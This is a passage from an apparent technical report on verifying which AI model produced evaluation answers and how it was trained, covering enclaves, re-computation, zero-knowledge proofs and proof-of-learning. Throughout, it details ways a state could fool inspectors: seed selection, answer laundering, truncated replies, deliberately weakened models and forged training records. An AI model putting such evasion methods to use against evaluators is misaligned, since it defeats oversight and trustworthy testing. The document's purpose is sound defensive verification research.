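Schnabl and colleagues published their design before the October attacks, and they claim it can withstand physical attackers because the memory is encrypted. That claim now looks too strong for the Intel and AMD enclaves, which they name as alternatives to Amazon's. They also suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can later choose which signature to trust. This makes forgery harder, since a cheater would have to break the type of chip that the verifier trusts. But it also puts the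 weights and the questions in every enclave, so breaking any one of them would leak both.

The chip maker could also cheat, because it holds the keys that certify its chips. It could certify a signing key that belongs to no real enclave, perhaps on its government's orders. This is one reason a rival state might refuse to rely on that country's chips. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud, so it could have cheated without another company's help.

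### Models too large for one chip

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2 TB model would need at least 25 H100s to hold its weights, and more for the calculations. All the processors and the connections between them would have to be inside the protected area, and the verifier would have to check each one, because a single unprotected chip could run something else.

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several graphics processors. The 2026 pilot also ran on only one processor, and Trask and colleagues name a protected cluster of many machines as the next milestone. So far, the approach has worked only for models far smaller than the largest ones, which an agreement would most need to cover.

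Speed may be less of a problem than model size. Trask and colleagues put their enclave's computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA engineering article rather than measurements from the pilot. Models that constantly move data between processors may slow down more. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between the CPU and GPU is the main bottleneck, and describes a system that reduces the delay by encrypting in advance the data it expects to need.

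A state could avoid the size limit by submitting a compressed copy, but this brings back the problem with the preparation step in Attestable Audits.

### Handing over the weights, watching the run, or sharing a data centre

If the state gave the verifier the model's weights, she could run the model on her own computers and would know which file had produced the scored answers. This is better evidence than any enclave offers, because she wouldn't need to trust a chip maker that the other side might influence. She could also examine the model's internal calculations and keep a reference copy for testing the deployed system later. But a state would normally refuse. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. They say developers do share weights for some high-stakes tests, mostly with evaluators with close ties to them,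 such as their own employees.

Alternatively, the state could keep the weights and let inspectors watch the test in its own data centre. They could see the operator start the job and read a hash on a screen, but the hash would be no more reliable than the state's software. If inspectors disconnected the test machines from all outside networks, no model elsewhere could answer the questions. They still couldn't tell which of the files on those machines was running unless they were allowed to check the disks and load the software themselves.

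In a jointly trusted data centre, engineers from both states would examine the computers before first use, agree on the software, and then guard the building together. The tested state would bring its encrypted weights, and the shared computers would hash them, compare the result with the state's commitment, and run the test. The hash would then come from a machine that neither side controls alone. Neither side could easily attach a device to the memory, so enclaves inside the building would be much harder to attack in the way the 2025 researchers did.

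Joint inspection and guarding would make up for some of the weakness of the chips, so the evidence of identity would be about as good as an enclave's is supposed to be. It would still depend on both sides' engineers being able to find hidden changes in a modern processor with billions of components. The state would also have to let its weights be decrypted in a building where its rival's guards work. No two rival states are known to have built such a facility for AI, so there are no measurements of how well it would work or how long an evaluation would take.

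## Checking outputs by re-computation and by zero-knowledge proof

Enclaves and jointly guarded data centres give the verifier reasons to trust the machine that runs the test. She can also check the answers afterwards, wherever they came from. Given a commitment to the weights, a prompt and an answer, she wants to know whether those weights produced that answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

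$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $W$ stands for the committed weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $F$ for the program that runs the model. The last input, $r$, is the seed, a number from which the software generates all its random draws.

The tested state must not choose the random seed. If a model completes a dangerous task in 90% of attempts, a state that could pick seeds would need about ten tries to find one that produces a failure. That failure would be a genuine output of the right model, so no check on the computation would detect the selection. The verifier should supply the seed after the state has committed to its weights.

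To check the claim, she can have a trusted computer run the model again, or she can demand a cryptographic proof from the state.

### Running the computation again

Re-computation needs a record that the state cannot change later:

1. The state commits to its weights and its inference code.
2. For each answer, it records the prompt, the seed and the output. It arranges the records in a Merkle tree and gives the verifier the root.
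3. The verifier draws a random sample of the records.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the weights, checks their hash against the commitment, runs the sampled prompts with the same seeds and compares the outputs.

If the state knew which prompts would be sampled before it committed to the records, it could use the genuine model for those prompts alone. Cankaya's design would also tie every pass through the model to the chip that ran it and the time it ran. The design repeats the computation on several kinds of trusted machine, so that a rival who had compromised one could not decide the result.

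If a share $f$ of the recorded answers is false and the verifier re-runs $n$ of them, her chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ = 5% and $n$ = 60, the chance is about 95%. With $f$ = 1%, she needs about 300 re-runs for the same chance, as with the random chunks of a Merkle tree. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 60 re-runs work about as well for a billion answers as for ten thousand.

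Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If ten answers in a million are false, the verifier has to re-run about 26% of the million for a 95% chance of finding one. This is a serious weakness for monitoring everyday use, but not for an evaluation, which may have only a few hundred answers, so the verifier can re-run them all.

The formula also assumes that re-running a false answer always exposes it. If it does so only with probability $d$, then $f$ becomes $fd$. With $d$ = 50%, the 60 re-runs in the example give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. The value of $d$ depends on how closely honest re-runs match the original, and they often don't match exactly.

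### Why identical inputs can give different tokens

Computers usually store a model's intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of each operation. The order of additions can therefore change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

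A graphics processor divides long sums among many small units. The division, and so the order of addition, varies with the chip, the software and batching, the practice of handling several users' requests together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on what else the service is processing. In mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the difference can grow if it changes which sub-networks a token passes through. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, lists expert routing and the order of addition among the causes of this variation.

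Most of these differences are too small to affect the text. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Because the model continues from the text it has already produced, one such change near the start can alter the rest of the answer. A verifier who required identical text would therefore wrongly accuse honest states.

One remedy is to make inference deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result. Engineers can fix the order of every operation. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have done so in training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%. Engineers can also replace floating-point numbers with integers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order of addition.

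Solberg built an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and software to serve it. For a single user, it generated text slightly faster than ordinary software running an 8-bit copy. With 32 users at once, it ran at 79% of the ordinary speed and took 2.7 times as long to start answering. A state might accept this slowdown during an inspection, but it would also have to accept it in daily use if the agreement required identical outputs then.

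### Comparing token scores under a shared seed

The verifier can instead allow for small differences. *DiFR* does this with a method called Token-DiFR, in which the provider and the verifier use the same seed. The software gives each possible token $t$ a score

$$s_t=\ell_t+T g_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's raw score for the token, $T$ the temperature and $g_t$ a random number generated from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest score. If the random numbers follow a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing a token according to the model's probabilities.

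The verifier calculates the scores with the claimed model and finds her own top token, $t^*$. If the provider's answer contains the token $\hat t$ at that position, the divergence is

$$\delta=s_{t^*}-s_{\hat t}.$$

Suppose her scores are 2.40 for "apple", 2.38 for "pear" and 0.90 for "plum". If the provider wrote "apple", $\delta$ is zero. If it wrote "pear", $\delta$ is 0.02, which rounding on another chip could explain. If it wrote "plum", $\delta$ is 1.50, which rounding could not plausibly explain.

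Without a shared seed, "plum" might have been a legitimate but unlikely draw, which is why the rank test needs hundreds of answers. With the seed, the verifier knows almost exactly which token the claimed model would have drawn, so each token in a long answer adds evidence. Token-DiFR works with unmodified vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In *DiFR*'s experiments, it accurately detected major misconfigurations even when the provider and verifier used different graphics processors. A lightly fine-tuned copy would be harder to detect, since it often chooses the same tokens as the original.

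### Recording the model's internal activations

A provider can also keep a record of its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token. Activations differ more between models than the output text does, so a short answer can be enough to reveal a substituted model. But they take up a lot of space. One set of activations for 32 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B takes 262 KB.

*TOPLOC*, a method presented at ICML in 2025, reduces the record of a model's activations to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. An ordinary hash would fail on the smallest rounding difference, so *TOPLOC* uses a locality-sensitive hash, which is designed to give similar values for similar inputs. The verifier runs the text through the claimed model, recomputes the activations and checks whether they are close enough to the record.

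In its developers' tests, *TOPLOC* caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of graphics processor. Checking an answer was also much faster than generating it, because a computer can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. These results are good evidence that the method would catch a provider that quietly compresses its model, but weaker evidence that it would catch a state that designs its deception around the method.

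Such a state could write a weak answer with a small model, or by hand, and then run that text through the claimed model to produce genuine activations, so the record would match. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this laundering. The shared seed defends against it, because the claimed model would not have drawn the weak answer's tokens with those random numbers. An inspection should therefore check the choice of tokens as well as the activations. Checking the tokens also solves the earlier problem that a state could calculate log probabilities with one model for text written by another.

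### Who runs the model again

*TOPLOC* and *DiFR* both require someone other than the provider to run the claimed model. Song notes that they work when the verifier holds the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and that the customer of a closed model never holds all three. An inspector from a rival state never does either. *VeriLLM* (2025) organises re-computation for networks of independent computers. Providers commit to a model's internal states in Merkle trees, and others then re-run randomly chosen parts. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass have designed CommitLLM, a similar audit for open-weight models that lets the provider keep its normal graphics processors and software.

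Two rival states would need a trusted computer that could hold the weights without leaking them, such as the jointly guarded data centre described earlier. Re-computation greatly reduces the trusted computing capacity required, because the state can run its services on its own chips and use the trusted computers only for the sample. Cankaya proposes disconnecting the trusted computers from outside networks and wiping their memory to prevent leaks.

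### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

The state can instead run the model itself and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a file that convinces the verifier that some set of weights matching the commitment gives this answer to this prompt. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights, and no outsider needs to run the model.

A much simpler check shows why verifying a computation can take less work than repeating it. Inference consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the state claims that $AB=C$, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, $v$, and check whether

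$$A(Bv)=Cv.$$

This check takes three million multiplications. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number $p$, as a clock wraps around at twelve, a wrong $C$ passes for at most one in $p$ choices of $v$. In Solberg's system, $p$ is about 2.1 billion.

The *Maverick* system (2026) uses a related idea to let a user's computer check a server's multiplications without extra work for the server. For Meta's Llama 4, whose weights fill about 400 GB, the user's computer stores only 3.3 GB. But part of that data comes from the weights, so a state with secret weights would need a trusted party to prepare it.

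A proof system applies the same kind of random test to numbers that the state has committed to but not revealed:

1. The state commits to the weights, once.
2. It runs the model, keeps the intermediate results and commits to those too.
3. It expresses the whole run as equations. Steps that are awkward to write this way, such as rounding, become entries in a table, and the state proves that each entry it used is in the table.
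4. Random numbers, chosen after the commitments, combine the equations into a few that are quick to check. If any original equation is false, the combined ones almost certainly fail.

The state can generate the random numbers by hashing the commitments, so it needs no live exchange with the verifier, and anyone can check the proof later. For 16,384 tokens run through the 32B model, Solberg's system commits to about 600 billion numbers and uses about 700 billion table entries. Solberg calculates an error probability of about $2^{-103}$, so a false proof is extremely unlikely to pass if the mathematics and the software are sound.

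Song points out that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid computation but not which machine performed it, so it doesn't establish the deployment link.

### What stays secret

Zero-knowledge proofs can reveal more than their name suggests, because the verifier has to know which equations to check, and those equations usually reflect the model's architecture. FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A state might regard architectural details such as the number of layers or the use of a mixture of experts as military secrets.

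Details of how the proof is produced can leak information too. Anthropic warned that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof might reveal something about the weights, and left this unsolved. In *NanoZK* (2026), each part of the model has a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 KB regardless of the part's width, so the proof's size reveals nothing extra. Song shows that if a system sometimes cannot produce a proof because of the numbers inside the model, each failure reveals something about those numbers.

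Some of the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. An inspector who ran a 500-question test forty times would have enough proofs to recover the weights. Solberg recommends the current version only for open-weight models.

None of these proofs hides the inspectors' questions from the tested state, because the state has to run the model on them. The inspectors therefore have to treat every question as known to the state once they have used it. An enclave, by contrast, can in principle protect both sides' secrets.

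### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

Proofs of inference became much faster between 2024 and 2026. zkLLM, published in 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference, according to Solberg. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured 388 seconds for zkLLM with Llama-2-7B. In March 2025 the company Polyhedra (2025) claimed about 150 seconds per token for an 8B model on one processor core. Later that year *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) introduced a proof about the weights that is reusable across questions.

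Progress has been uneven. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) still needed about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and only 16 tokens, using 32 threads on ordinary processors. The fastest systems use graphics processors and software written for them:

| System | Date | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Up to 13B | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
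| Attestable | August 2026 | 31B | 53 tokens per second | Yes, according to the company |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | 400B | 110 tokens per second | Yes |
| Solberg's Sable | November 2026 | 32B | 44 tokens per second | No |

The three systems from 2026 each used one graphics processor. Attestable's figure comes from the company, which calls its results "alpha", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae reports that Attestable has not published its code. Sable's figure is its speed when proving 4,096 tokens, which took 92.5 seconds.

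FlashProve's 400B model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Anthropic says VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve does the same in about nine seconds per request when it processes requests in batches of 24. It also loads the weights into the GPU one section at a time, so it needs only one 80 GB GPU. Enclaves have to protect all the GPUs that hold a large model at once, so proofs currently handle large models better.

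Proving inference still takes much more computing than running it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve at 72 to 94 times the computing of ordinary inference. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. Before the first proof, the system spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they cover, but that baseline is Solberg's own serving software, so the two ratios don't show which system is more efficient.

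FlashProve's headline speed counts every token that passes through the model, including the prompt. By default, a proof covers only one new token after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply without measurably reducing speed, but it applies a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. This would be a serious gap in a treaty inspection, because a state could stop the model just before it finished planning an attack and prove only the harmless part. Solberg's proofs rule this out because they cover the random draws and the rule that ends the reply.

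### The proof covers a copy of the model

These systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, whereas most services use floating-point numbers, and the two versions often produce different words. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differed between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

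*Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports a test on 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None matched the integer model at every token, so an honest service that ran the original model could not have proved any of them under the strict rule.

The parties could agree to evaluate the integer version, but the result would then describe a slightly weaker model than the floating-point one. For two newer Qwen models, Solberg's integer versions scored 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU's exam questions and 1.4 to 1.7 points lower on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. For a cap on a dangerous ability, a loss of this size may be acceptable if the parties set the limit a little lower. But small average losses on general tests don't guarantee a small loss on the ability in question, so the developer's own floating-point scores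 on similar tasks would still be useful.

Song tries to avoid the integer copy. The service runs normally and records its intermediate results, and a background program later proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within rounding error. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is false, $k$ samples detect this with probability $1-(1-\sigma)^k$, the same formula as for re-computation.

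Here, though, no verifier draws the sample. A hash of the record selects it, so a dishonest provider can keep changing the record until the hash selects only honest steps. Song assumes up to $2^{64}$ attempts and therefore asks for far more samples than an inspector would need if she drew them herself:

| False share the proof must catch | Samples in each of three groups |
|---|---|
| 50% | 105 |
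| 30% | 205 |
| 20% | 327 |
| 10% | 691 |

At the default setting of 50%, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every reply and still pass. Lowering the setting to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. A customer worried about being overcharged might tolerate the default, but a state could use it to spoil every dangerous answer. One independent researcher produced the design, and its full proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

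Other designs reduce computation further by checking only part of a model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of layers and reports results for three models, with only one run of the largest, Llama-2-70B. If a state altered one of 80 layers and the proof covered eight, the change would go undetected nine times in ten. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces the full proof with checks along a path through the network, which take about 12 milliseconds to verify, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But its evidence includes the weights on that path, and its guarantee is weaker.

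### Proving a whole benchmark score

*Trust from afar* proposes attaching a proof to every answer, so that the verifier can grade the answers herself and be confident that the score belongs to the committed model. This is already practical for short questions. At FlashProve's reported speed, generating proofs for 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes on one graphics processor. The proofs would take up 9.4 GB, and the verifier would need about two and a half hours to check them.

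A single proof could instead cover the whole score, letting the two parties convince a third state of the result without showing it the questions. The state being tested would prove that the committed model answered a committed list of questions and that a fixed program graded the answers. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions. If another AI model grades the answers, the proof also has to cover that model's computation, and if people grade them, the third state has to trust those people.

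The most important tests are much longer. A simulated cyberattack may take an agent hundreds of thousands of tokens, while FlashProve handles at most 1,024 at a time and Solberg's largest proof covers 16,384. Part of the proving work grows with the square of the length, and that part is about half the total at 16,384 tokens. A proof eight times as long might therefore take around four hours, compared with under seven minutes for the 16,384-token proof. Memory is a tighter limit, since the 16,384-token proof already used 72 of the graphics processor's 96 GB. For a long agent test, re-computation is more realistic than a zero-knowledge proof for now.

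### Cost, trust and readiness

| | Re-computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for each answer checked | No more than the original run, usually less | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original run |
| What the verifier has to trust | A computer that both sides accept | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Who else can see the weights | The trusted computer | Nobody, if the proof is truly zero-knowledge |
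| Ordinary floating-point models | Yes, with a margin for rounding | Only in early prototypes |
| Long tests | Yes | Not yet |

Zero-knowledge proofs suit rival states better than re-computation in principle, because neither side has to trust the other's chips or let its weights leave the country. Each state could also write its own software to check the proofs. Re-computation takes less computing and works with the models that states already run, but it depends on a computer that both sides trust. A state could reduce the computing needed for proofs by proving only a sample of its answers. If it committed to all its answers and the verifier then chose one in a hundred for it to prove, the added computing would fall from about 72 times the original amount to about 72% of it.

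Anthropic publicly committed to developing a "prototype of provable inference" that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. In May 2026 that summary still described real-time proofs for the most advanced models as a prospect for the coming years. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development and let outside evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

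Anthropic demonstrated the prototype on a compressed copy of Meta's model, not on Claude. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. The program that creates the zero-knowledge proofs has not been formally checked. The published code is labeled unmaintained, according to Ticong, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

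## Linking the committed model to the declared training run

The checks described so far can tie scored answers to a committed file, but they don't show where the file came from. Suppose a state declares a training run that used 20,000 chips for three months, then submits a model that 100 chips could have trained in a week. Or suppose it submits the model that the large run produced, but first trains it further to fail at planning attacks. In both cases, the hash would match and the zero-knowledge proof would pass. To catch the deception, the verifier needs evidence about the training itself.

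Most research on such evidence began with ownership disputes, in which a company wants to prove that it trained a model that a thief also claims. The thief has the finished weights and tries to invent a training history for them using little compute. A cheating state would also invent a history for finished weights, so the same attacks apply. The cost of these attacks matters less, however, because a state might spend more on a convincing forgery than honest training would have cost.

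### Proof-of-learning

Training moves the weights a little at a time. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on the batch. In the simplest version,

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\,g_t,$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the step. The result depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the settings. Anyone who has all three can repeat any part of the run.

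*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) describes a way to verify a training run by repeating parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the training settings. The trainer then encrypts this record for the verifier and publishes it with a date. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps up to the next one, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

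Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the trainer saves the weights every 100 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. If the verifier re-runs 20 segments chosen at random, this takes 2% of the original training compute. If the trainer faked a tenth of the segments, her chance of picking at least one fake segment is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the trainer faked only ten of the 1,000, her chance falls to 18%.

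Re-running a segment also exposes its data to the verifier. The hashes prevent the trainer from swapping in other data, so the trainer can withhold each batch until the verifier asks for it. If a language model saw each piece of training data about once, the checks in this example would reveal roughly 2% of that data. Jia and colleagues' image models went through the same 50,000 pictures 200 times, so checking even one 100-step segment per pass would eventually have revealed nearly all of them.

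The verifier also has to check the model's starting weights. Otherwise a state could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the starting weights were a lucky random draw. Developers draw starting weights from a known distribution, and the verifier can use a standard statistical test to check whether the recorded weights fit it. In the experiments, the smaller image model failed this test after seven training steps on average and the larger one after a single step. If a run starts from an existing model, the verifier also needs a training record for that model, and so on back to random weights.

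### How much difference to allow

An honest re-run rarely reproduces the saved weights exactly, because chips round and add numbers in different orders, as they do when re-computing outputs. In training, each small difference feeds into the next step. Jia and colleagues repeated an entire run of the smaller model with the same starting weights and data order. The distance between the two sets of final weights was about 95% of the baseline, which is the distance between two models trained from different starting points. After a single step, the distance was about 0.1% of the baseline.

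The verifier therefore has to use short segments and accept a limited difference. If $W_{t+k}$ is the saved checkpoint and $W'_{t+k}$ is her own result after $k$ steps, she accepts the segment when

$$d(W'_{t+k},W_{t+k})\le\delta,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance. She sets $\delta$ above the largest error that honest hardware produces and well below the distance between unrelated models. Settings that force the hardware to behave more consistently cut the full-run error of the smaller model to about 57% of that distance, but they slowed training and cost more than a percentage point of accuracy. They didn't help the larger model.

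### How forgers pass the check

Jia and colleagues argued, but didn't prove, that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a way to use the tolerance to forge a record with less computation than training.

Working from the finished weights, the forger draws random starting values and rearranges them so that the largest value sits where the finished model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The rearranged values pass the statistical test, although they are already close to the finished model. The forger then fills in evenly spaced checkpoints between these values and the finished model, each within the tolerance of the next.

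An attacker who fakes training checkpoints still needs training data that appear to produce them. The attacker alters real images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier re-runs a segment of the training, the weights stay close enough to the next fake checkpoint for it to pass.

Honest training of the smaller model took 78,000 gradient calculations. Each forged step took 31, and the forgery needed about 1,000 steps to pass under every distance measure the researchers tried, so it took roughly 40% as many calculations as honest training. It also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of the data.

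A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack depended on lenient verification settings, with segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. On the harder image dataset, it failed when the verifier made the segments and the tolerance ten times smaller. But they also built forgeries that worked across different settings, with a fraction of the computation the earlier attack needed.

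One weakness they exploited was how Jia and colleagues' verifier chooses which segments to re-run. To save effort, it re-runs only those with the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that forgeries contain sudden jumps. A forger who knows this can make the largest changes genuine and hide the invented ones among the small changes.

Choosing segments at random, by contrast, can miss a single large change. A state could record its large run honestly and invent one segment that jumps from the strong model to the weak one it submits. Re-running 20 of 1,000 segments at random would miss the invented one 98% of the time, although the size of the change would reveal it. A verifier should therefore re-run a random sample, the segments with the largest changes, and the segments just before the submitted model. As with sampled answers, she shouldn't announce the random sample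 until the state has committed to the whole record.

### Whether anyone can prove the check secure

Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can yet prove any version of proof-of-learning secure, for two reasons. First, the verifier would need to know exactly how large hardware errors can be at each point in honest training, and no theory predicts this. Second, she would need to know that a forger cannot use the finished weights as a shortcut to a valid training history. Many paths can lead to nearly the same weights, and whether a shortcut exists is an open question in learning theory. Fang and colleagues did not find a practical attack based on the second problem.

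They do offer a partial repair, which ties the tolerance to the size of the change. If $g$ is the recorded change to the weights over a segment and $g'$ the verifier's, she accepts the segment only if

$$\|g-g'\|<\min(\|g\|,\|g'\|).$$

If the record shows the weights moving by 0.02 and a re-run moves them by 0.001, the two results differ by at least 0.019. A fixed tolerance of 0.1 would accept this difference, but the new rule allows less than 0.001 and would reject it. The new rule stopped every attack published by then, although a forger might still find a way around it.

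Even a training record that passes verification may misstate the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes "forgeability", in which a trainer replaces some examples in the record with others that produce almost identical changes to the weights. A state could use this to hide, for instance, that it had trained its model on examples of deliberately failed attacks. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an open research problem.

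### Making a false record harder to write

A trainer can make a training run harder to forge by committing to its random seed before training starts, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A forger needs convenient initial weights and a convenient data order, and a committed seed removes much of the freedom to choose them.

The researchers also check the data using the fact that a neural network does unusually well on examples it has just seen, an effect that fades as training continues. If the record lists certain examples as used between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show this temporary improvement on them and not on others. The verifier only has to run the model on the examples, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. The researchers report that their procedures catch every attack known from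 the proof-of-learning literature, as well as others.

Their test shows that the listed data were used in training but is much less able to rule out other data. It often missed undeclared sequences that Liu and Sharma added to the training data. This matters because a state that deliberately weakened its model would list the ordinary data truthfully and leave out the examples that taught the model to fail.

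A training record is also easier to trust if the trainer doesn't write all of it. Shavit proposes that chips hash the weights they hold at random moments, which would provide outside evidence if the chips resisted tampering. Inspectors would request the training record and check that the weights behind each hash match the recorded run. A state that forged a history for its weak model would then also have to explain the hashes from chips that were training its strong one.

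### Removing the tolerance

If re-running the training gave exactly the same weights, the verifier wouldn't need to allow a tolerance that a forger could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences between chips.

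A few results fall so close to the boundary between two rounded values that two chips may round them differently. If the software rounds to two decimal places, for example, one chip might compute 0.12499 and round it to 0.12, while another computes 0.12501 and rounds it to 0.13. The trainer records which way it rounded these results, and the auditor follows the record. The researchers trained an image model with 23 million parameters and GPT-2 with 117 million, and got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA graphics processor.

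If re-running the training reproduces the weights exactly, two parties who disagree can find the first step where their results differ. They compare hashes of the weights at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps takes 17 comparisons, after which they need to re-run only that step.

This helps only if someone has repeated the run independently or can re-run enough of it to notice a mismatch. When one state is checking another, doing either requires a computer that both trust with the weights and data. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre of this kind "a tall order".

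### Checking the run while it happens

Liu and Sharma's system, described in an earlier section, re-runs training steps while training is under way. At each step it records fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimizer's internal state (the running totals that training software keeps between steps). It then re-runs about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. If 300 steps are false, the chance that it re-runs none of them is about 5%. A single false step would escape 99% of the time, but that one step would have to make the entire change to the model.

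The researchers inserted, removed and replaced sequences in the training data of a model with 100 million parameters. The system checked 1% of the training steps and detected these changes almost every time when they were large enough to count as effective poisoning by the standards of earlier research.

The disguised checking program runs on the trainer's own machines, so it doesn't need a separate data centre. Since a government's engineers might manage to alter that program, an inspector would want to run it on hardware that both states had examined.

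### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A state could instead prove, without revealing its weights or data, that it carried out every training step correctly. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what its developers call the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma report that a proof takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model could take about 28 hours, and proving 100,000 updates could take more than 300 years on one machine.

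These proofs also expose the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier must know the training algorithm to check the proof, and that developers often treat the algorithm as a trade secret. A state might guard its algorithm more closely than a company does.

Another kind of proof covers the result of training rather than the steps, a distinction drawn in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights and then proves how well the model predicts a set of texts. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The paper reports times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these cover only the benchmarked operations.

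This proof doesn't establish the model's history, but it could still reveal a small model presented as the product of a large run. Prediction error falls fairly predictably as developers use more computing and data. If the submitted model predicts text no better than one trained with a hundredth of the declared computing, the state would need to explain why. The check would miss a model that the state had trained to fail only at cyberattacks, because that model would still predict ordinary text well.

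The largest models on which researchers report results are still far smaller than those an agreement would cover:

| Method | Largest model | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | About 23 million parameters | The re-run segments fit the record, within a tolerance |
| Controlled rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | The whole run repeats exactly |
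| Checking during training (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | The repeated steps are correct and the records join up |
| Proof of every step (*zkDL*) | 10 million, at the speed given above | Every proved step is correct |
| Proof of the result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | The committed model reaches a stated error |

A trillion-parameter model is 500 times the size of Liu and Sharma's largest model. Exact re-running may be the easiest method to scale up, since DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have already made some training runs deterministic, though for their own purposes and not to convince a hostile inspector.

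### Limiting how far a model has moved

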